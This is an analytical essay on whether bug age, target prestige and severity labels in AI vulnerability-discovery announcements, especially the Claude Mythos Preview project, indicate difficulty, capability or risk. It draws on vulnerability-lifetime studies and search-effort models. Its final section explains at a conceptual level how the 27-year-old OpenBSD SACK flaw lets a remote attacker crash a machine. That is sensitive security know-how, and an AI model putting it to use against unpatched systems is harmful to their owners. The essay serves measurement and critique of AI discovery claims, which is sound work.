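# Judging AI discovery claims: whether bug age, target prestige and severity labels track difficulty or risk

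## What a discovery claim can be evidence of

A discovery claim is a public statement that an AI system has found something previously unknown, offered as evidence of what the system can do. Companies and researchers make such claims about software security flaws, open mathematical problems and laboratory science. Most readers cannot check how hard the discovery was, so the announcement usually relies on a proxy, which is an easily reported feature, such as the age of the flaw or the fame of the program, used in place of what readers want to know.

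On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The public announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), used three proxies at once: bug age, target prestige and severity. It described a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system reputed to be one of the most hardened in the world, and reported thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and gave about fifty organisations access so that they could repair important software first.

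Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who ran the tests, were more guarded about the count. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, they explained that the model had assigned the severity ratings. Professional reviewers had read 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of them. More than 99% of the flaws had not yet been fixed, so Anthropic could not responsibly publish the details. Readers in April therefore had a handful of worked examples and could judge the rest only by proxies such as bug age, target prestige and severity labels.

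### The life of a software flaw

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use to break a security property, for instance by reading private data or taking a service offline. An exploit is a working method for doing that, and a patch is a code change that removes the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. An N-day is a vulnerability that is public and has a patch, but that attackers can still use on any machine whose owner has not installed the patch.

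A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), authorised organisations assign the numbers. Many of them supply the affected software; others are research groups or firms that run bug bounties. A CVE number means that one of these organisations accepted the flaw as a vulnerability, without considering how hard it was to find.

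Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, divide the life of a vulnerability into four phases:

| Phase | Begins when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a change to the code introduces the flaw | somebody finds it |
| 2 | somebody finds it | the public learns of it |
| 3 | the public learns of it | a patch is available |
| 4 | a patch is available | the last affected machine has the patch |

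Phase 2 is dangerous or harmless depending on who finds the flaw. Phase 3 disappears if the finder and supplier publish the flaw and the patch together, as many projects do, usually through coordinated disclosure. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a centre that helps finders and suppliers work together, describes the process. The finder reports the flaw privately to the supplier, an analyst checks the report and ranks it against others, and the supplier develops and tests a fix. Then the public learns of the flaw, and whoever runs the software installs the fix. By convention, the finder waits 90 days before publishing, or about 45 days from the patch if the patch comes early.

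Even choosing a bug's starting date can take judgement. One of the April examples was a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used library for decoding video. The underlying mistake dates from 2003, but it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code around it. Carlini and colleagues counted from 2010 and called the flaw 16 years old.

Most of the labour comes after discovery. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of what its models have found in open-source software, and on 2 November it listed 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, including 3,225 that it sent directly without outside review, and it knew of 629 that maintainers had patched. The dashboard doesn't show how many machines have the patches. This matters because much real-world harm comes from N-days, flaws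 that already have a patch. The patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can still exploit it on machines that haven't been updated. Almost all of a 27-year-old bug's age comes from phase 1, when nobody knows of the flaw and so nobody can attack through it.

### Difficulty, search effort, neglect, capability and risk

*Difficulty* is how much competent search a discovery takes with a stated method. For example, a payroll program might miscalculate only when a clerk switches currency on 29 February while a colleague is printing. A person reading the code might need a month to notice the flaw, while a tool that tries every combination of dates and settings might need an hour. We therefore can't say how hard the flaw was to find without knowing the method.

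*Search effort* is the relevant work people have already done looking where the discovery was made. If a bank pays forty firms to attack its login page but none to read the code that prints its statements, the search effort on the printing code is zero, even though the bank's security budget is large.

*Neglect* means that little searching has been done, so even an easy discovery can go unmade for years. Suppose an office scanner's driver has had its master password in plain text on the third line since 1999, but nobody outside the manufacturer has opened the file. The first outsider to open it will find a very old flaw in about a minute.

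*Capability* is what a system can do reliably across a class of tasks, at a known cost and with its failures counted. Suppose an examiner hides 100 flaws in a set of programs. One system finds 60 of them and raises 5 false alarms. Another finds only the most obscure flaw and raises 900 false alarms. The first system is more capable, even though the second system's single find makes a better anecdote.

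*Risk* is the expected harm from a flaw or a capability, and it depends on who can use it, what is exposed and how fast defenders respond. A defect in an electronic lock poses little risk while the only such lock is in a workshop, but the same defect in the same code poses a serious risk once the lock is fitted to two million front doors.

A flaw's difficulty can be a poor guide to its risk, as two flaws in the April post show. In FreeBSD, another open-source operating system, the model found a 17-year-old flaw in which the code accepted more data than it had room for. Carlini and colleagues called it relatively simple, but it let anyone on the internet take complete control of a server running a common file-sharing service. The FFmpeg flaw is far subtler. It appears only when someone builds a single video frame out of 65,536 slices, where real video uses a handful, and both human reviewers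 and automated tools had missed it. The same team judged that it was not critical and would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

### Three inferences in a row

An AI discovery claim invites readers to infer difficulty from a proxy such as bug age, capability from difficulty, and risk from capability. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that even an ordinary test score is an inference rather than a direct measurement, because treating the score as evidence already assumes some theory of what being capable means. A discovery claim requires more inference than a test score, and the people making the claim usually spell out less of it.

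Carlini and colleagues argue that the bugs remaining in critical software are "almost by definition" hard to find, because people audit it so often that almost all the trivial ones are gone. That is reasonable if the auditing covered the code containing the bug, but their own account of the FreeBSD flaw suggests that it may not have. They stress that a model can be run over essentially every important file, including those that a person would skip on the assumption that somebody must already have checked them. One would expect to find a simple flaw that had lasted 17 years in such a file.

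A flaw's age alone cannot show how hard it was to find, because age also depends on how much people searched. Suppose a flaw takes an average of *d* weeks of competent search to find, and people spend *s* weeks per year searching that code. If each week of search has the same chance of success, the probability that the flaw survives *t* years is exp(−*st*/*d*). An easy flaw might need two weeks of search, in code that gets half a working day a year (*s* = 0.1). A hard one might need 200 weeks, in code that gets ten weeks a year. The ratio *s*/*d* is 0.05 for both, so each has about a 26% chance of lasting 27 years. Age is evidence about that ratio, and inferring difficulty from it requires a separate estimate of search effort, which announcements rarely supply.

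We also can't assume that people search a program equally hard over time. Alexopoulos and colleagues cite earlier studies that found no clear decline in the rate of new discoveries in a program. Where the rate did decline, people may have been looking less, with many flaws still there. A famous target raises the same problem, because its reputation applies to the whole system, while the relevant search effort is what people spent on one part of it. Severity ratings have even less to do with difficulty, because they describe what an attacker could do with a flaw once it is found.

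If a discovery really was hard, there is good reason to take it seriously as evidence of capability, because a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had reported. Language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). But the benchmark uses known flaws, so the models may have remembered answers rather than worked them out. Carlini and colleagues turned to zero-days to rule out memorisation.

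A single zero-day does not show how many attempts failed. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings. The team warned that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight. Published examples are also selected. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an April 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie called the announcement a "highlight reel" and asked how often the model flagged sound code as vulnerable. Later figures partly answer that question, since the outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. But reviewers gave priority to the most severe reports, and in the April set-up another run of the model had screened each report before any person saw it. The false-alarm rate of the unscreened output is still not available.

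A discovery may also be partly due to something other than the model. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) cites many older tools whose results depended on search strategy, the software around the tool and the handling of false positives. If a cheaper system would have found the same flaw, the discovery is poor evidence that the new model is an advance. Schneier and Lie also raised this point, noting that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of the published examples with smaller public models.

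**From capability to risk.** *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) uses the three standard questions of risk assessment: what could go wrong, how often it will happen, and how bad it will be. Testing a model identifies something that could go wrong and gives part of the answer on how often. The rest depends on attackers, who will adopt a tool if it cuts their costs, lets them reach many more victims, needs little skill or helps them evade defences. How much harm follows depends on who they are, and on whether the tool lets them do something new or brings in people who could not attack before.

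Lukošiūtė and Swanda give the example of phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to trick people out of passwords or money. Language models write such messages well and cheaply, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT. Another monitoring group saw attacks drop suddenly that year and attributed the drop to the closure of a free domain-name service. This suggests that the difficulty of writing emails had never been what limited phishing, though Lukošiūtė and Swanda allow that attackers may just have been slow to adopt the tools. The figures are now old, but the argument does not depend on them.

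Access and defence can change the risk a model poses even when its capability stays the same. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counted 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had used two of them. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was oversold, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic told the maintainers first and kept the model from the public, both of which are meant to limit exploitation. The count reflects how these particular flaws were handled and doesn't show how much harm the same model would do in an attacker's hands.

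### Who prefers which sign

Anthropic sells access to its models and gains from a striking story, and in April it also had to justify withholding a product. But nearly all the flaws were still unpatched, so the age and location of a few repaired ones were among the only details it could safely release. Safety does not justify leaving out the false-alarm rate of the raw output, because that figure would not help an attacker.

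Every report takes up maintainers' time, and many maintainers are volunteers. In an update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that some had asked it to slow down. Maintainers care whether a report describes something they need to fix, which is a narrower test than the finder's. Anthropic's newer scanning service produced 34 published reports about curl, a tool for transferring data. By VulnCheck's count, curl's maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Anthropic's rate of true positives includes real bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainer will probably never fix, so its totals can differ widely from the maintainers' even if neither side has miscounted.

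VulnCheck, a security vendor with its own products to sell, keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. It judged the project by exploitation and fixes, and put the fixes at 217, the number of entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic's dashboard, which counts every reported flaw that the company knows maintainers have patched, showed 629 on the same date. Anthropic itself describes confirmed findings as only one proxy for impact, and patches as a more reliable one that lags behind.

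Journalists need something a reader can grasp in a line, and finders know that "27 years old" needs no explanation. CERT/CC's *Hype, Marketing, and Unwanted Attention* observes that a flaw with a catchy name, such as Heartbleed, is technically no more dangerous, but that the publicity can force suppliers to prioritise it. CERT/CC adds that press attention is often out of proportion to severity and sometimes starts with the finder's own marketing. Scepticism also makes headlines. Infosecurity Magazine's November coverage of the VulnCheck post, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), led with the contrast between thousands of reports and few repairs, and the summary under the headline gave the number of repairs as 217.

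## How long vulnerabilities normally stay in code

Vulnerabilities in large open-source projects last about four years on average before they are fixed. Roughly one in ten lasts longer than nine and a half years, and a few have lasted more than twenty. A 27-year-old flaw is unusually old, but how surprising it is depends on how many other flaws the finder found in the same search, how old the code was, and which date the finder counted from.

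A vulnerability's lifetime runs from the code change that introduced it to the change that fixed it. Most projects keep their history in a version-control system, usually git, which stores each change as a dated record called a commit. The fix is fairly easy to locate because programmers often name the CVE in the commit. The change that introduced the flaw is harder to locate because whoever wrote it didn't know it was a flaw, and other programmers may have rearranged the surrounding code many times since.

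### Dating a flaw from its fix

Alexopoulos and colleagues studied 11 projects written mainly in C or C++, including the Linux kernel, the Firefox browser, and Chromium, the open-source code on which Google builds Chrome. They could link 5,914 of the projects' 11,959 CVEs to a fix. For 1,171 of those, in Linux, Chromium and the Apache web server, maintainers or other researchers had already traced the commit that introduced the flaw. The team had to estimate when the other flaws were introduced.

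To estimate when a vulnerability was introduced, the team used Git's "blame" command, which lists the commit that last changed each line of a file. They ran it on every line that the fix removed and on the lines next to many of those it added, leaving out comments, tests and blank lines. This usually produced several commits with different dates, so the team averaged the dates, weighting each commit by the number of times the command identified it. For example, if six lines date from the start of 2010, three from the start of 2013 and one from the start of 2015, the estimate is 2011.4, or about May 2011.

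Across the 1,171 known cases, the true average lifetime was 1,248 days, and the estimates were 117 days too long on average. Errors for single flaws were much larger, with a standard deviation of over 900 days, so the method is unsuitable for dating an individual flaw. Group averages are more reliable because the errors largely cancel. The margin is about 395 days either way for a group of 20 flaws and 176 days for a group of 100.

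An earlier tool, VCCFinder, picked the commit that the command had pointed to most often. Its designers checked a sample by hand and put its accuracy at 96%, but Alexopoulos and colleagues measured about 40% on the known cases. They suspect that the designers' checking was too generous, because it is so hard to tell by hand which change created a flaw.

Some flaws are introduced more than once. One Linux flaw appeared in 2015, and a programmer unknowingly removed it about a year later while tidying the code. It came back six months after that, and somebody fixed it within a month. Alexopoulos and colleagues measure such a flaw's lifetime from its first appearance to its last fix, because they reason that users who install only critical patches would probably have missed the accidental repair.

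### Eleven projects, eleven averages

The team obtained lifetimes for 5,436 of the CVEs. The mean was 1,501 days, or 4.1 years, and the median 1,078 days, or just under three years. The projects differ a great deal:

| Project | Mean lifetime (days) | Median (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium (browser) | 758 | 585 |
| FFmpeg (video decoding) | 1,092 | 846 |
| Firefox (browser) | 1,339 | 1,082 |
| Linux kernel | 1,733 | 1,364 |
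| QEMU (machine emulation) | 1,744 | 1,554 |
| Wireshark (network analysis) | 1,834 | 1,475 |
| Apache httpd (web server) | 1,900 | 1,576 |
| PostgreSQL (database) | 2,337 | 2,140 |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 2,602 | 2,509 |
| PHP (programming language) | 2,872 | 2,676 |
| Tcpdump (network capture) | 3,169 | 3,236 |

An eight-year-old flaw is slightly younger than average in Tcpdump and nearly four times the average in Chromium. The 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw from Anthropic's April announcement is more than five times its project's average, so it stands out more than its age alone would suggest. (The mean of the 11 project means is 1,943 days. It is higher than 1,501 because it gives Tcpdump, with 115 CVEs, as much weight as Chromium, with 1,580.)

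The age of flaws largely tracks the age of the code. For Firefox, Chromium, Linux and Apache, the team worked out how long ago each line had last changed, as of 1 July each year. Flaws were younger on average than the code as a whole, but the two ages rose and fell together. In Firefox, the average age of the code fell slightly over the years, and the average age of the flaws also fell.

Across all the projects, the average lifetime of fixed vulnerabilities rose by about 43 days per year. The trend was clear in Chromium, Linux and Apache, weaker in four other projects and absent in the remaining four. Alexopoulos and colleagues think the likelier explanation is that new flaws keep arriving as before, while the code and the flaws in it get older together. In 2010 a kernel developer gave the journalist Jonathan Corbet a more hopeful explanation, that programmers now fix flaws faster than they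 add them and are working through the ancient ones. Alexopoulos and colleagues reasoned that this would have changed the shape of the distribution of lifetimes, leaving fewer young flaws, but the distribution kept its shape and only stretched. If they are right, someone searching in 2026 should expect to find older flaws than an equally skilled person searching in 2010.

### How old the oldest find should be

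The pooled lifetimes follow an exponential curve quite closely. The share of flaws that last longer than *t* days is about exp(−*t*/1501). The curve is within 2.5 percentage points of the observed figure at every decile, and it fits significantly better than the usual alternatives, such as a power law.

Such a curve arises when every flaw has the same constant chance of discovery, here about 22% a year. An old flaw may then be no different from one fixed in its first month, except that by chance nobody found it sooner. Alexopoulos and colleagues lean towards this reading, describing their results as consistent with a random order of discovery within a project. The curve can't establish it, though, because a mixture of easy and hard flaws in code that people search unevenly could produce much the same shape.

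The curve puts 9% of flaws beyond ten years, 2% beyond 16 years, and 0.14%, or about one in 700, beyond 27 years. But one in 700 is the chance for a flaw picked at random. The finder announces the oldest flaw in a batch, which is more likely to be that old.

The expected age of the oldest flaw in a batch depends on the average lifetime and the number of flaws. If 1,000 flaws all start on the same day and have an average lifetime of 1,501 days, the first discovery comes after 1,501/1,000 days on average, or about a day and a half. The second takes another 1,501/999 days, and so on until the last flaw, which takes a further 1,501 days. The expected age of the last flaw when it is found is therefore 1,501 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1000). The sum in brackets is the harmonic number H(1000), about 7.49, which gives about 11,200 days, or 31 years.

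| Independent finds | Expected age of the oldest (years) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 12.0 |
| 100 | 21.3 |
| 1,000 | 30.8 |
| 10,000 | 40.2 |

Every tenfold increase in the number of flaws found adds about nine and a half years to the age of the oldest one, even if the finder gets no better at finding difficult flaws. Under the same assumptions, a batch of 1,000 has about a 75% chance of containing at least one flaw older than 27 years. Anthropic reported thousands of flaws in April, so a 27-year-old one among them is roughly what these assumptions predict.

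The prediction is rough because it extends the curve well past the range where it fits the data. The fit is excellent up to about 4,200 days and usable up to about 5,000 days (13.7 years). The curve puts 3.6% of flaws beyond 5,000 days, but the study found only about 2% there. The curve's estimate that 2% of flaws last more than 16 years is therefore probably too high for these projects at that time. Only the first two rows of the table are within the usable range.

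The curve fails there because it has no upper limit, but a flaw can't be older than the code it is in. Record-keeping probably contributes too. A quarter of the CVEs were in Linux, which moved to git in 2005, so a study that ended in 2020 could not use git history to trace those flaws back more than about 15 years. For the 6,009 flaws that outside firms had confirmed for Anthropic by November 2026, the formula gives an oldest age of 38 years, which would predate the first version of Linux. In a batch that large, the age of the oldest code searched limits the age of the oldest flaw. OpenBSD split off from an older system in late 1996, so a 27-year-old flaw there dates from the project's first few years.

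The exponential curve also fits the pooled data better than it fits some of the individual projects. In an exponential distribution, the median is 69% of the mean. Chromium and Linux are fairly close, at 77% and 79%, but the ratio is 96% in OpenSSL, and in Tcpdump the median is higher than the mean. The calculation also assumes that finds are independent, so if a model finds the same mistake copied into thirty files of the same age, those should count as one find.

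### Why other studies give different ages

Other studies have found typical vulnerability ages from one month to five years. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) covered 682 open-source projects, most with a single vulnerability in the sample. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) examined OpenBSD by hand, and *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended that work to 2020 and added Firefox.

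Two counts cover only the Linux kernel. Kees Cook (2016), in *Security bug lifetime*, used dates that Ubuntu's kernel team had worked out. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, used the "Fixes:" tags, which kernel programmers use to name the commit they are repairing. Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Secret Life of CVEs*, matched CVE numbers to commit messages across nearly ten thousand projects.

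| Study | Flaws counted | Clock starts at | Typical age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | 5,436 CVEs, 11 projects | weighted average date of the lines around the fix | mean 4.1 years, median 3.0 |
| Li and Paxson | 3,094 CVEs, 682 projects | newest line that the fix changed | median of project medians 1.2 years |
| Ozment and Schechter | 87 OpenBSD flaws | the May 1998 release | median at least 2.6 years |
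| Shi and colleagues | 263 OpenBSD and 1,630 Firefox flaws | release containing the newest line | median 1.3 years (OpenBSD), 0.8 (Firefox) |
| Kees Cook | 557 Linux CVEs | release containing the change that Ubuntu's team identified | mean about 5 years |
| Qu | about 125,000 Linux bugs of all kinds | commit named by the fixer | mean 2.1 years, median 0.7 |
| Przymus and colleagues | 22,700 CVEs, 9,800 projects | first public mention of the CVE | median 34 days |

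The 34-day figure in the last row measures how long a project takes to deal with a flaw people already know about. Przymus and colleagues count from the first public appearance of a CVE number, either in a commit or in the catalogue, to the last commit in a project that mentions the number. They also leave out cases that took more than a year. Their "lifetime" therefore excludes almost all of the years that the other studies measure.

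Li and Paxson deliberately chose the newest line so that their estimate would almost never exceed the true age. When Alexopoulos and colleagues tried this rule on their known cases, it underestimated the age by 347 days on average. Li and Paxson found that 6.5% of the flaws they studied appeared to be less than ten days old, and a manual check showed that somebody had recently edited the same lines for another reason. Even under this rule, a third of their CVEs were more than three years old. The oldest, in the login system Kerberos, was over 21 years old when its maintainers patched it in January 2016.

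Ozment and Schechter's figure is a minimum for a different reason. They studied 140 flaws that came to light in OpenBSD between May 1998 and November 2005. Of these, 87 were already in the May 1998 release, and their ages are counted from that release, no matter how much earlier the code was written. They also tried to fit exponential models and couldn't. Because the 27-year-old flaw was also in OpenBSD, this is another reason to treat the 31-year calculation as a rough guide.

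Shi and colleagues did something similar with Firefox. They treated version 4.0, from March 2011, as the browser's first version and gave every older flaw that date. Their median vulnerability lifetime for Firefox is 308 days, while Alexopoulos and colleagues found 1,082.

For the Linux kernel, Cook's figure of five years matches Corbet's 2010 finding and is close to the 4.7 years in Alexopoulos and colleagues' data. Qu's average is less than half as long, most likely because Qu counted bugs of every kind, only 158 of which had a CVE number. One would expect vulnerabilities to last longer than ordinary bugs, which often bother someone, because many vulnerabilities cause no trouble until an attacker gives the program unusual input.

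These studies disagree about whether some kinds of flaw last longer than others. Li and Paxson found large differences, from a median of 230 days for SQL injection, where an attacker slips database commands into a web form, to 781 days for buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for its data. Alexopoulos and colleagues also found differences when they pooled all 11 projects, but no significant differences within Linux, Chromium or Firefox individually. General coding errors such as infinite loops had the longest average lifetime of any kind in the pooled data, at 1,761 days, but the shortest in Firefox, at 715 days. The pooled differences arise because projects with long-lived flaws also have more flaws of certain kinds, an instance of Simpson's paradox.

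The type of flaw seems to matter less than the project, though timing flaws may be an exception. In Qu's count, which covers one project, race conditions (flaws that appear only when two operations overlap in time) lasted 5.1 years on average, against 2.2 years for the most common type of memory error. Qu sorted bugs by keywords in the commit messages and ran no significance test. Timing flaws also had the longest average in Alexopoulos and colleagues' Linux data, at 1,905 days (about 5.2 years), but their sample may have been too small to confirm a real difference.

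Severity had little connection with age in either study that compared them. Li and Paxson found a correlation of −0.06, close to zero. Kees Cook's average ages for kernel flaws were 5.0 years for low severity, 5.2 for medium, 6.4 for high and 3.3 for critical, but the critical average was based on only two flaws. Two days after publishing it, he raised it to 5.2 years in a follow-up post, *CVE-2016-5195* (2016), because a third critical flaw had come to light. The change implies that the third flaw was about nine years old.

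### One flaw with two ages

Shi and colleagues dated every flaw twice, once from the newest line that the fix changed and once from the oldest. The two dates gave the same release for only 38% of the OpenBSD flaws and 44% of the Firefox ones, so the age of the others depends on which line is used.

One of their examples is a flaw in the OpenBSD function sys_fktrace. In November 2017 the developers fixed it by deleting the whole 64-line function. Sixty-three of those lines had last changed in August 2017, just before release 6.2, and the other dated back to release 4.5. OpenBSD puts out a release about every six months, so the two releases are about eight and a half years apart. The flaw was therefore less than four months old if counted from the newest line, but more than eight years old if counted from the oldest. Neither method involves reading the code to see when an attacker could first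 have used the flaw.

Even someone who reads the code has to choose which date to count a flaw's age from. Carlini and colleagues reported their FFmpeg flaw as 16 years old, but it would have been 23 if they had counted from the original mistake. Either age is defensible if the finder states which date was used. A finder who wants a striking number can pick the earlier date for each flaw without saying anything false, and has many chances to do this in a batch of several hundred flaws.

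Linux's git history starts with version 2.6.12, so any older bug appears to begin there. In *Bugs fixed and introduced in each kernel release*, a table from the Linux news site LWN, 368 "Fixes:" tags point to that version and only 50 to the next, so many of those 368 bugs must be older than recorded. Cook kept such flaws and dated them to the start of the git history. Alexopoulos and colleagues dropped them from their known cases because the false start date would have made them look too young. Both choices lower the average age, the second by removing some of the oldest flaws.

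### Flaws that nobody has found

These studies include only flaws that someone has found and fixed. Suppose a ten-year-old program started with 100 flaws, and people have found 60 of them, which were two years old on average when found. A study of that program would report an average lifetime of two years. The other 40 flaws are already ten years old. If a new tool found them all tomorrow, the average would rise to 5.2 years, even though the program had contained the same flaws all along.

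Ozment and Schechter studied flaws that were already in OpenBSD in May 1998. Reports of these flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, which they took as evidence that fewer were left to find. They were responding to Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, which had been unable to rule out a constant rate of discovery in any given piece of software. Still, the one model that fitted their data estimated that people had found only 68% of the original flaws by the end of 2005. That leaves about 40, each at least seven and a half years old, in a system whose developers were known for their attention to security.

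Comparisons between years are risky for the same reason. In Qu's data, kernel bugs from 2010 lasted 9.9 years on average and bugs from 2022 only 0.8. Qu notes that a bug from 2022 can't yet have lasted ten years, and prefers to compare the share found within a year, which rose from 0% to 69%. Qu calls that rise real progress, but the 0% is almost certainly a result of missing tags. LWN's table has no "Fixes:" tags in any release from 2.6.12 to 2.6.37, which came out in January 2011, so a programmer who fixed a 2010 bug within a few months would have left no tag for Qu to count.

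Studies that rely on CVE numbers also leave out many flaws. Of the 263 OpenBSD flaws that Shi and colleagues collected, 136 had no CVE number, so such a study would miss about half of them. Which flaws get numbers also changes over time. The Linux kernel project began assigning its own on 13 February 2024, and the total has surged since, according to TuxCare's *3 Months of Kernel CVEs* (2024). Average lifetimes for kernel flaws from before and after that date are therefore based on different selections of flaws.

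An AI system that reads a whole codebase can find only the flaws that are still there, while the lifetime studies describe flaws that people have already removed. If every flaw has the same daily chance of discovery and programmers add new ones at a steady rate, the two groups have the same spread of ages, and the 31-year calculation applies to both. If some flaws take longer to find, they accumulate. Suppose programmers add two kinds in equal numbers, one that lasts a year on average and one that lasts nine. The average age at discovery is five years, but at any moment the code contains nine slow flaws for each quick one, and their average age is 8.2 years. A tool that found a representative sample of them would report older flaws than past discoveries suggest, whether the slow ones were subtle or were in files that nobody read.

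The lifetime data can't distinguish between those two explanations. Alexopoulos and colleagues looked for an effect of automated testing on lifetimes in Linux and found none, but they had no measure of how much people had searched each part of the code. Ozment and Schechter had the same problem in 2006. They wrote that to tell whether flaws were getting harder to find, one would have to adjust for how many people searched, how long they spent and how skilled they were, and vulnerability reports don't record any of this.

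## Whether an old bug was hard to find or nobody had looked

An old bug may have lasted because it was hard to find, or because nobody competent had read the code around it. Telling which requires knowing how thoroughly people had already searched that code.

Let *p* be the chance that one day of relevant search finds the flaw, and let *E* be the number of such days that people have spent. The flaw goes unfound on each day with probability 1 − *p*, and on all *E* days with probability (1 − *p*)^*E*, which is very nearly exp(−*pE*) when *p* is small. The flaw's age affects this probability only through *E*, which usually grows over time but barely grows for some code.

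The table gives the chance that a flaw lasts 25 years, depending on how hard it is and how many days people spend searching in that time:

| | 10 days of search | 1,000 days of search |
|---|---|---|
| Easy flaw (*p* = 0.1 per day) | 37% | practically zero |
| Hard flaw (*p* = 0.001 per day) | 99% | 37% |

The easy flaw in neglected code is as likely to survive as the hard flaw in well-searched code, but knowing how much the code was searched helps tell them apart. If the code started with equal numbers of easy and hard flaws, 27% of the survivors are still easy after 10 days of search, but virtually none are after 1,000 days.

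The formula also gives a rough limit on how easy an old flaw can be to find. When *p*·*E* is above 3, the chance of survival is below 5%, so a flaw that has survived *E* days of search probably has a *p* below 3/*E*. A flaw that survived 1,000 days of search probably takes more than 333 days of search to find on average, while one that survived only ten days probably takes more than about three.

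Only effort that could have found the flaw counts towards *E*, so running a tool that could never trigger it adds nothing. If people have used several methods, each has its own *p* and *E*, and the exponent is the sum of the products *pE*. A language model is another method with its own *p*, and it may easily find a flaw that human readers find hard. In that case, the discovery is good evidence about the model, and the flaw's age adds little.

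### How often anyone returns to old code

Few projects record how long people spend reading their code, so Lohn (2018), in *Timelines for In-Code Discovery of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Supply-Chain Attacks*, used edits as a substitute. Lohn counted the lines and files that changed between successive versions of Firefox, glibc (a library that most Linux programs rely on) and a smaller GNU program. Lohn assumed that a well-disguised flaw is found only if somebody edits the line that contains it, and an obvious one if somebody edits anything in the same file. Most flaws should fall between the two.

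In Lohn's model, the share of code that has changed after *n* versions is *A*(1 − e^(−λ*n*)), where *A* is the share that will ever change and λ is the rate at which that share changes per version.

| Code | Share that ever changes (*A*) | Rate per version (λ) |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, lines of C++ | 78% | 0.04 |
| Firefox, C++ files | 87% | 0.30 |
| Firefox, lines of JavaScript | 32% | 0.05 |
| glibc, C files up to version 2.15 | 28% | 0.16 |
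| glibc, C files from version 2.16 | 77% | 0.99 |

On these figures, about two thirds of the JavaScript lines in Firefox would never change. The same was true of nearly three quarters of glibc's C files until version 2.16, so even an obvious flaw could have stayed in one of them indefinitely. Only about 1% of the lines in glibc's C code changed per version. Lohn cites a serious glibc flaw that was in every version from November 2008 until it was discovered in February 2016.

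Code that people never edit makes up a growing share of what remains unexamined. In the model, 22% of C++ lines in Firefox never change. After 43 versions, those lines would make up 58% of the lines nobody had edited. If editing is what exposes flaws, the oldest flaws, subtle or not, will increasingly be in code that nobody edits.

Edits to a file are only a rough measure of how hard people have searched it for bugs, because an auditor can read code closely without changing it and a programmer can change a line without noticing what is wrong with it. Lohn's method also leaves out testing and the detection of attacks. It does show that effort can differ enormously within one program, so an audit of the project may have missed the file that contained the bug.

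### The crash in OpenBSD

The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw is in code that handles acknowledgements, the messages a computer sends to report which bytes it has received over the internet. In 1998 OpenBSD adopted selective acknowledgement, or SACK, which lets the receiver report separate ranges, such as bytes 1–10 and 15–20, so the sender has to resend only what is missing. The sender keeps a list of the gaps, called holes. Each new acknowledgement may shrink or delete a hole, or add one at the end of the list.

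Carlini and colleagues describe two mistakes that each look harmless. In the first, the code checks that the end of an acknowledged range is plausible but doesn't check the start. Normally this makes no difference, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10.

The second mistake matters only if one acknowledgement deletes the last remaining hole and also requires a new one. The code then tries to attach the new hole to an entry that no longer exists, writes to an invalid address and crashes the machine. That combination should never occur, because the acknowledged range would have to start at or before the hole and also after the highest byte acknowledged so far.

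OpenBSD could treat a start as both before the hole and after the highest byte because of how it compared positions. Each byte's position is a 32-bit number that returns to zero after about 4.3 billion. To decide which of two positions came first, OpenBSD subtracted one from the other and looked at the sign. That works for positions less than 2^31 (about 2.1 billion) apart, as real ones always are. Because of the missing check, an attacker could supply a start about 2^31 away from the real data, which made both comparisons come out true.

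This mechanism is better evidence that the bug was hard to find than its age is. Someone reading the code had to notice a missing check that seemed not to matter, then connect it to a branch that seemed unreachable. The bug would also be hard to find by random testing because, by the arithmetic above, the false start has to land in a band about as wide as the distance from the hole to the highest acknowledged byte. If that distance is 10,000 bytes, a random 32-bit number lands in the band about once in 430,000 tries, and the rest of the acknowledgement must also fit.

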